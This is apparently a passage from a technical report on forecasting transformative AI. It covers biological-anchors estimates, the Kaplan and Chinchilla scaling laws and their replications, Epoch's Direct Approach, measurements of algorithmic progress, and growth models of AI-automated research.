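The lifetime and evolution anchors, which critics find strangest, hardly affect the median. The reserve gets much less attention, but raising it to the highest figure Cotra mentioned as defensible shifts the median more than removing any single anchor. A brain 100 times faster than she assumed would raise the median by about 3 OOMs, more than any change in the table. Testing the estimate only by dropping one anchor at a time would therefore miss its most damaging error, a wrong assumption about the brain's speed.

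The tails of the forecast are more sensitive than the median to the choice of anchors. Dropping the evolution anchor removes much of the probability that AGI needs a very large amount of compute, and dropping the lifetime and short-horizon anchors removes most of the probability that it arrives early.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, thinks the whole method is flawed. *Moore's Law*, an account of his argument, compares telescopes with eyes. Both form images in the same way, but they differ by so many orders of magnitude in every important respect that measuring one doesn't help predict the other. He likewise sees no reason to expect an AI algorithm to be as efficient as the brain's. The evolution anchor is also flawed in his view, because scientists in a laboratory design things so differently from natural selection.

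Yudkowsky also expected new paradigms to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander explains in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Yudkowsky meant the kind of change that made it possible to build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900. A steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent such a change.

Carlsmith and Cotra published before Yudkowsky made this argument, but some of what they wrote bears on it. Carlsmith says his estimates don't assume that brains and computers have similar operations or architectures. He estimated how much computation would be enough, and a very different system could need less. This answers only part of the objection, because it covers running a system once the right software exists, while Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with what it takes to find that software.

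To estimate how far human designs fall short of natural ones, Cotra cites a brief investigation by Paul Christiano. It found that human technologies tend to use 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more energy than their natural counterparts and cost 3 to 5 orders of magnitude more to manufacture. If AI follows the same pattern, comparing it with brains is imprecise but still informative. Cotra also checked her framework against existing systems. It implies that the models of 2020 should be well short of mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was "not obviously inconsistent" with what they could do, but the test is weak because nobody has a good way to compare a language model's abilities with a bee's.

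The two sides disagree less about new paradigms than it seems, because Cotra expects later discoveries to reduce the training compute required. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force route, so the date estimated from it is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky finds it hard to rule out that researchers will devise a far more efficient method, and he thinks Cotra's forecast is more likely to be too late than too early. He later argued for treating the anchors as bounds.

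Karnofsky spends more time on the opposite worry, that current methods will never match human reasoning without fundamental breakthroughs. He accepts that breakthroughs may be necessary, but argues that the forecast would be too early only if researchers couldn't make them over several decades, even with large amounts of money and talent entering the field. He also doubts the critics' distinction between pattern recognition and true understanding, because people's understanding often fails in unfamiliar situations too.

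Alexander finds in his review that, as of 2026, no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had arrived. The scaling laws had mostly held, and the largest error in Cotra's model was its rate of algorithmic progress. He credits Yudkowsky with predicting that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median, since Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed early or someone would find a replacement. Alexander thinks the average of the anchors was close to a plausible value, but he can't tell whether the method worked or Cotra got lucky.

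## How far scaling laws can be extrapolated

Cotra's formula uses a scaling law to estimate how much data a model with about 3e14 parameters would need. Researchers fit these laws to far smaller models. The largest model in an influential early study, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), had 1.5 billion parameters, more than five orders of magnitude fewer.

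A language model trains by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts, roughly the average surprise per token, in units called nats. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula for the loss L:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second and third terms are the extra loss from limited parameters and limited training data, respectively, and together they make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, multiplying the number of parameters by ten cuts the second term by more than half. E, A, B, α and β all come from the fit.

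Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size (N) against data (D). Loss is lowest when N grows as C^a and D grows as C^(1 − a), where C is training compute and a = β / (α + β).

### Why two studies disagreed about model size

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows as training compute to the power 0.73, so most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which means that model size and training data should grow about equally. If compute rises 100,000-fold, the optimal model is about 4,500 times larger with an exponent of 0.73 and about 320 times larger with an exponent of 0.50.

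"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its rule for dividing compute between model size and training data on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, a model four times its size, and beat Gopher on most tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had gone wrong by not matching the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much each training step changes the model, to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the older setup, then corrected one detail at a time. On one of their two datasets, a moved as follows:

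| Setup | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| The 2020 setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup at the start of training for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and other settings for each model size, without the decay | 0.50 |

The reproduction starts at 0.84 rather than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally found 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size. Learning-rate decay, the suspected cause of the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results, had little effect. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives an overlapping explanation, attributing the difference to how the 2020 study counted parameters and its reliance on small models.

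These mistakes are worrying for forecasters because they were worst in the smallest models. Leaving out the last layer, for example, understates compute by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. This changes the slope of the fitted line, and the resulting error grows the further the line is extended. A close fit did not reveal the problem: in the reproduction with the wrong exponent, the power law still accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the best model size.

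### The Chinchilla replication

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the third of the three methods, which fits the loss formula directly. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a published chart. Each point's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that had very little data per parameter and unusually high losses. They refitted the formula to the other 240, then repeated the fit on 4,000 random resamples of those runs to estimate the standard errors.

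| | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| a | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The original paper gave an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. The refit's interval is about 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would take about 600,000 training runs. The DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed that the interval was too narrow because the team's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. When the team resampled the data to get the interval, the program barely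 moved from its starting values, so every resample gave nearly the same answer.

The refit also removes an inconsistency. The original fit implies about 70 training tokens per model parameter, although the team trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit implies about 20, in line with the other two methods. This agreement is good evidence for the refit, even though the refit relies on data read off a chart.

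*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and found that Chinchilla's practical advice held. The wider literature is less reliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 scaling-law papers and finds that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to replicate them.

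### What the exponents mean for compute

If a developer splits compute optimally, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), so the term A / N^α shrinks as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The data term shrinks at the same rate. Reducible loss therefore falls as C^(−γ), with

γ = αβ / (α + β)

The original exponents give a γ of about 0.155 (0.154 when rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, as in the paper), and the refit gives 0.178. Cutting reducible loss tenfold takes 1/γ orders of magnitude more compute, which is 6.5 with the original fit and 5.6 with the refit. If compute grows at a steady 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, that takes 13 years with the original fit and about 11 with the refit.

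If the errors in α and β are independent, the refit's standard errors move the 5.6 figure by only about 0.2 OOMs. The early-stopping mistake moved it by 0.9 OOMs, several times more than the statistical uncertainty a careful forecaster would have carried through.

Uncertainty in E can matter much more when a forecaster is estimating the compute needed to reach a particular loss, and it matters more the closer that loss is to E. According to the refitted formula, Chinchilla has a loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 is reducible. Suppose some ability requires a loss of 1.867, which is 0.05 above the best estimate of E. With γ fixed at 0.178, reaching it takes 2.8 OOMs more compute than Chinchilla used. If E is one standard error higher, at 1.847, it takes 4.5 OOMs more, and if E is one standard error lower, it takes 2.1. If E is above 1.867, no amount of compute is enough.

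### When the shape of the curve is wrong

All of these figures assume that the formula keeps its shape, and the data often can't show whether it does. Kaplan and colleagues used a power law without a floor, in which loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), though they acknowledged that it would have to flatten out eventually. The refitted Chinchilla formula, which has a floor, gives a loss of 2.55 at 1e20 FLOP, and the loss is falling at almost exactly the same rate there. Extending both curves from that point to 1e26 FLOP gives 1.88 with the floor and 1.28 without it. It would have been hard to choose between them using only runs near 1e20 FLOP.

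*Skaling* (2026) measures how much the Chinchilla formula's error grows outside the range of the data it was fitted to. On one set of training runs, the formula explains 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error far outside the fitted range is about three times its error inside. On another set, it explains 99.2%, and the error grows more than sixfold. On the first set, an alternative formula roughly halves the error inside the fitted range but is hardly better far outside it.

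One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods used budgets of up to 3e21 FLOP, and their test at Chinchilla's scale, 5.8e23 FLOP, was about 2.3 orders of magnitude higher. They acknowledged that they had only two comparable runs at that scale and that the line they had assumed was straight bent slightly at high compute. A training requirement of 1e35 FLOP is another 11 orders of magnitude beyond Chinchilla.

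Developers might also run out of text first. The formula describes training in which the model sees each piece of text at most once. By the 2022 estimates, a model with 10 trillion parameters should train on 216 trillion tokens, over 150 times as many as Chinchilla. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, notes that compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. The paper found that the usual remedies, repeating the data and enlarging the model, eventually lead to overfitting, meaning that the model gets worse on text it has not seen. With stronger regularization, which penalizes large parameter values, loss again fell steadily as model size increased. But when the supply of text is fixed, loss levels off above E.

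### The data exponent in biological anchors

Cotra's data exponent of 0.8 is close to that of Kaplan and colleagues, who found that data must grow as N^0.74 to avoid overfitting. Under Chinchilla's compute-optimal rule, data grows roughly as N^1. Over 5 OOMs of growth in N, the difference of 0.2 between Cotra's exponent and Chinchilla's adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 OOM to the data requirement, and therefore 1 OOM to training compute.

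Cotra's scaling law and the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter agree at about 4 billion parameters, if one token counts as one data point. At her 3e14 parameters, her law gives 6.5e14 data points and the Chinchilla rule gives 6e15, about nine times as many. Switching to the Chinchilla rule would raise the three neural network anchors by about 1 OOM, or two years at 0.5 OOMs a year. It would slightly lower the genome anchor, because that model has only 7.5e8 parameters, fewer than the 4 billion at which the rules agree. It would also make the estimate more sensitive to the brain's speed, since the requirement would grow as the square of that speed instead of the 1.8th power.

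One order of magnitude is small compared with the 22 that Cotra's estimate spans. The data exponent is one of the better-measured inputs to her forecast, and correcting it would not have improved the forecast much.

### Epoch's Direct Approach

Scaling laws can also replace the comparison with brains altogether. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method they call the Direct Approach. It starts from the assumption that a model is at least as competent as a human expert if nobody can tell its work from the expert's. The calculation then asks how low the loss has to be for that to happen:

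1. A perfect judge who reads a model's text learns on average L − E nats per token about whether a person wrote it. This is the reducible loss.
2. Going from 50% to 90% confidence takes about 1.76 nats on average, so the judge needs 1.76 / (L − E) tokens.
3. People are worse at this than a perfect judge. If they need s times as many tokens, they can tell after k = 1.76 × s / (L − E) tokens.
4. The forecaster chooses a k long enough to cover a demanding piece of work, such as a scientific paper, and solves for the loss.
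5. The scaling law converts that loss into compute.

Epoch AI's forecast based on this method takes its two human inputs from an internal poll. The median slowdown factor s is 53, and the 80% interval for k is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. By the original Chinchilla formula, a typical human judge would spot a model trained with Chinchilla's compute after about 400 tokens. Raising that to 21,000 tokens requires a reducible loss about 50 times smaller and 11 orders of magnitude more compute, for a total of about 6e34 FLOP. The refitted formula gives a total of about 3e32 FLOP.

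The result is an upper bound because there may be easier ways to automate science than imitating scientists perfectly, just as a model can play Go very well without playing like a person. But the bound is reliable only if the scaling law and the judge are. The law was fitted to internet text, not scientific papers, and a paper with invented results might fool a judge who can't repeat the experiments.

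Because k grows only as C^γ, each factor of ten in k adds about 6.5 OOMs to the compute requirement under the original fit. The poll's interval for k spans about 2 OOMs, which corresponds to 13 OOMs of compute. Adding the spread in s gives a standard deviation of roughly 7 OOMs, not counting errors in the law itself. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs than biological anchors, but in this form its estimate is no more precise.

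Epoch AI narrows the distribution in two ways. Like Cotra, it lowers the probability of requirements that past training runs make implausible, here those near or below 1e25 FLOP, about the size of the largest run in 2023. It also multiplies each requirement's distance from 1e25, in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths, because the method gives an upper bound and the forecast needs a central estimate. A requirement of 1e32 becomes 1e30, and one of 1e39 becomes 1e35. The choice of five-sevenths is a judgement, and the scaling data don't support it over, say, a half.

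Combining this with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2084. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 breakdown of the method, reports a median of 2033 from the interactive version and shows how far the median moves when the inputs change. The last row comes from a separate notebook with a later starting point.

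| Change | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' slowdown factor of 5–100 instead of 6.6–433 | 2033 | 2039 |
| Judges' slowdown factor of 2–5 | 2033 | 2076 |
| Text must pass for ten times as long | 2033 | 2057 |
| Refitted Chinchilla formula | 2054 | 2044 |

Better judges push the date back because they are harder to fool. The third row moves the median by 24 years. Dividing 6.5 OOMs by today's growth rate would suggest a much smaller shift, as would dividing the 4.6 OOMs left after the five-sevenths adjustment. In this model, growth slows as spending approaches a ceiling and algorithms approach a limit, so the extra OOMs fall in the slowest years. The refit lowers the notebook's median requirement from 1e36 to 1e34 FLOP, close to the drop in the hand calculation above.

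Barnett and Besiroglu call their estimate highly speculative, but argue that its advantage is that people can test it. They suggest measuring s by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and recording when they become 90% sure whether a person wrote it. Choosing k is harder, and they consider it probably the largest uncertainty. One could compare the method's predictions for chess or Go with the compute those games actually took, but nobody has a similar check for scientific research.

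### From loss to useful ability

A forecaster could know a future model's loss exactly and still not know what the model will be able to do. By the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Some of that gain may come from other changes in training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four, and a forecaster could not have predicted from the loss which subjects would improve.

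Some researchers predict benchmark scores directly from compute, without first predicting loss. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. This weakens the claim that benchmark scores are unpredictable, but it doesn't provide a way to convert those scores into the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do.

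### Scaling reinforcement learning

Chinchilla's formula describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever worked. Much of current models' skill at reasoning and at acting on their own comes from this stage. In early 2025, RL could still take little compute compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

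Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves after RL with compute C:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, and A is now the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

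That match is impressive, but the extrapolation covers only a factor of two, or 0.3 OOMs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise finds that predictions are highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) extrapolates by model size instead, from models of up to 32 billion parameters to one of 72 billion, only a little over a factor of two.

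The ceiling is particularly hard to estimate early. While C is far below C_mid, the curve is close to R0 + (A − R0) × (C / C_mid)^B. A higher ceiling combined with a larger C_mid then gives nearly the same early results, so early data can't distinguish a method that is about to stall from one that can still improve a lot. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) ran into this problem and could fit the full S-curve reliably at only one model size, 20 million parameters. The study also found that a model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after extensive RL more closely than its performance before RL, which supports forecasts based on loss.

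Ceilings are also hard to express in terms of effective compute. Khatri and colleagues found that different training methods plateau at different levels of performance. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. No multiple of the original compute would match that change, because the lower-precision method would never reach 0.55 however long it ran. Davidson's framework rules out such improvements.

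## Measuring algorithmic progress

Forecasters need to know how fast algorithms improve to project effective compute. Researchers infer the rate by comparing models from different years and adjusting for the compute each one used. A gain of 3x a year means developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result. Most estimates also include gains from better training data, because the available records don't separate these from gains from better algorithms.

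### Adding time to a scaling law

One method takes the Chinchilla formula for loss and lets each parameter and each token count for more in later years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted this version to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023:

L = (A / N^α) × exp(−α_year × t) + (B / D^β) × exp(−β_year × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and α_year and β_year set how fast the two terms shrink when model size N and data D stay fixed. The formula omits the irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it. A year of progress in using data has the same effect as multiplying D by exp(β_year / β), and the corresponding factor for N is exp(α_year / α). Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add. For example, if effective data doubled every 14 months and effective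 model size every 21, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, since 1/14 + 1/21 = 1/8.4.

Ho and colleagues estimate a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This equals 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of formula. The study tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gives a similar median but an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x a year.

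The formula assumes that every lab has equally good algorithms at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that labs choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some of the improvement that came from algorithms. If labs with worse algorithms compensate by using more data, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to algorithms.

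Some evidence supports the second case. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. If the data term shrinks by 4% a year with N and D fixed, the improvement is equivalent to having 2.7 times as much data each year when β is 0.04, but only 1.1 times as much when β is 0.37. Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the study overstates the growth rate about ninefold, which would turn 3x a year into 1.13x. He warns that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

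### Comparing models with the same score

The other common method picks a score and tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The result depends heavily on the score chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. The second rate would be about a 250,000x reduction a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the estimates differ. Early models can reach an easy score with somewhat more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

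To avoid relying on one score, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve in the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they estimate both from 1,324 results. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with rescaled numbers. They then relate a model's capability S to its training compute C:

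S = k ln C + b

The slope k is how much the capability score S rises with more compute, and b is the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, in three generations of its Llama family. The average is 0.168, so ten times the compute raises S by about 0.39. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute alone would have to grow by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, to raise S by the same amount, so software improved by about 6x a year.

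The estimate of k is the weak point, because each generation had only four models. The three estimates of k are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which imply gains of 5x, 4x and 20x a year, with 95% intervals that together run from 1x to 50x. A lower k attributes less of the improvement to compute and more to software.

The scale is also uncertain. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ because modelling assumptions determine the size of a step on the scale. One unit near the bottom may not represent the same improvement as one near the top. The intervals for software progress leave out this uncertainty, because they come from the scatter of b around its trend and take the capability scores as given.

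A Bayesian version of the index gives each model a distribution of plausible abilities instead of a single value. In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent rebuild, four of ten runs converged on a second solution that placed human skill levels slightly differently, which moved the dates at which AI reaches those levels by a few months to years. Including this uncertainty in the estimates of k and b would probably widen the 1x to 50x range.

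### Frontier gains and catch-up gains

Measuring how quickly other developers catch up gives much higher estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, applies the same-score method to models from 2023 to 2025 and measures the trend at several capability levels. The median trend is 16x a year, and a subjectively weighted average is about 60x. Individual trends range from 2x to 30,000x, and the highest covers less than seven months of releases.

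One critic of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that its result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. In the discussion, the author reran the analysis without those two models and got 44×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include.

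Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an older language model, with 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large model. Distillation doesn't help the developer of the most capable model advance the frontier, because there is no better model to copy.

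The frontier rate is based on how much more compute a developer would have needed to match today's best model with older methods. Nobody tests this at full scale. It could be the higher of the two rates if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns near the frontier, because the older methods would then need an enormous amount of compute.

Takeoff forecasts should use the frontier rate, because they track the effective compute of the largest run. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 OOMs, and software gains follow the frontier rate of 2.7x a year, a gap of 4 OOMs takes 3.9 years to cross. With the catch-up rate of 60x a year instead, it would take 1.7 years.

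| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute needed for a given pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8–6.3x (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Software quality of the most capable models | 6x | 1–50x (95% intervals for three families) |
| MIRI | Least compute needed for a given score, 2023–2025 | 16–60x | 2–200x (80%, around an overall guess of 20x) |

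Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by a co-author of the 2024 study, widens that study's interval to 1.5–64x using updated data. The review's best guess for all of training is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. It also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model with similar training compute. The difference in their exam-style test scores implies about 2x to 5x a year.

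### Gains that grow with scale

If software efficiency improved 10x a year, it would have increased a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' algorithms look. Two possible explanations are better data and that some algorithms save more compute the larger the training run.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. As training compute C increased, the Transformer's reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The ratio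 of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Extending these lines to a typical training budget of 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, gives a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM:

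| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352x |
| Dividing compute between model size and data by the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6x |

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude. At 1e16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20x.

The exact figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues used models of at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated by more than four orders of magnitude. If they change the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. They also didn't test data quality or post-training. The broader finding is more reliable, because the Transformer's advantage already grows within the experiments.

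Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of these results to estimate how fast efficiency would have improved without larger training runs. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Nearly all of that slower gain would still have come from the switch to Transformers.

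### Why one multiplier is not enough

If an algorithm's benefit depends on scale, software efficiency and physical compute are no longer separate factors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts the usual assumption with an extreme alternative. With Q for the quality of algorithms, the two are:

capability = Q × C

capability = min(Q, C) × C

Suppose Q is 1,000 and C is 100, in arbitrary units. Making the algorithms ten times better raises capability tenfold under the first formula but does nothing under the second, because there isn't enough compute to use them. Ten times more compute raises capability tenfold under the first formula and a hundredfold under the second. A forecaster who uses the first formula when the second is correct would credit algorithms with gains that also required more compute. If compute stopped growing, the forecaster would then expect too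 much from better algorithms.

The measured rate also depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger modern Transformers of the same design. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against a standard Transformer.

This is a problem for forecasts that define the training requirement using 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 was already a Transformer, so the 352x gain from replacing LSTMs is not progress since 2020. The other two factors in the table multiply to just under 10x, and some of that also came before 2020. Three years at the usual 3x a year would give 27x. Better data and post-training could account for the difference, but we can't tell from a rate averaged over 2012 to 2023 whether they did.

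Scale dependence leaves it uncertain how fast algorithms will improve if compute stops growing. Forethought notes that past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that future progress will be slower too. But larger training runs may make available useful algorithms that did not work at smaller scales, so past progress may be a poor guide.

### One wrong slope, two errors

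Forecasters can use the same scaling slope to estimate both the distance to AGI and the speed of progress towards it. Suppose frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and physical compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Suppose also that AGI is 2.2 units above today's best model, an illustrative figure, and that the true slope is 0.4 units per OOM of compute.

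The distance to AGI is then 2.2 / 0.4 = 5.5 OOMs. Compute accounts for 0.24 units of the yearly rise, or 0.6 OOMs, and software for the other 0.31, or about 0.78 OOMs. Together they add about 1.38 OOMs a year, so AGI is four years away.

If the forecaster instead thinks that each OOM adds only 0.3 units, the distance grows to 7.3 OOMs, which pushes the forecast later. But compute now seems to explain only 0.18 units of the yearly rise, so the forecaster attributes the other 0.37 units, or 1.23 OOMs, to software. The speed rises to 1.83 OOMs a year, which pulls the forecast earlier. The two errors cancel exactly, and the forecast is still four years.

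They cancel only because compute keeps growing at its past rate. The table shows the forecast in years for other compute growth rates, assuming software keeps adding the same number of units a year.

| Future growth of physical compute | True slope (0.4) | Mistaken slope (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.6 OOMs a year | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.2 OOMs a year | 2.8 | 3.0 |

If compute stops growing, the mistaken slope makes the forecast more than a year too early, because it attributes to software progress that came from compute. The errors also don't cancel when the forecaster estimates the distance another way, such as by comparison with the brain. A forecaster who uses the correct distance of 5.5 OOMs but takes the speed from the mistaken slope would expect AGI in three years instead of four.

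## Growth models and the feedback from automated research

Past rates of algorithmic progress come from years when people did nearly all the research. To work out what happens once AI does it, most forecasters use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to software, it reads

dS/dt = θ × R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the units. λ describes how well research can be divided among more people. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by only 41%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays constant, S rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

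Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous. Research drives progress, but progress keeps up a steady percentage rate only if research input also keeps growing. The percentage growth rate of S is θ × R^λ × S^(−β), which stays constant when λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S. Software then grows r times as fast as research input, where

r = λ / β

This ratio is the returns to research. If r is 0.5, research input has to double twice for software efficiency to double once.

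### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose AI takes over all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The percentage growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), and each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

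The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 60 months | 25 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 17 months | 22 months |

At r = 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 23 months. Software can't improve forever, so a modeller has to set a limit. A fixed number of human researchers who also made the first doubling in three months would need about 256 years to make ten.

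A smooth distribution for r can therefore produce two separate groups of outcomes. Suppose r follows a bell curve centred on 1 with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.2. After three years, about 67% of runs have made fewer than 20 doublings, and about 27% would have made more than 40 if software had no limit. Only 6% fall in between. The median run makes 12 doublings, so a forecaster who looks only at the median learns little about the second group.

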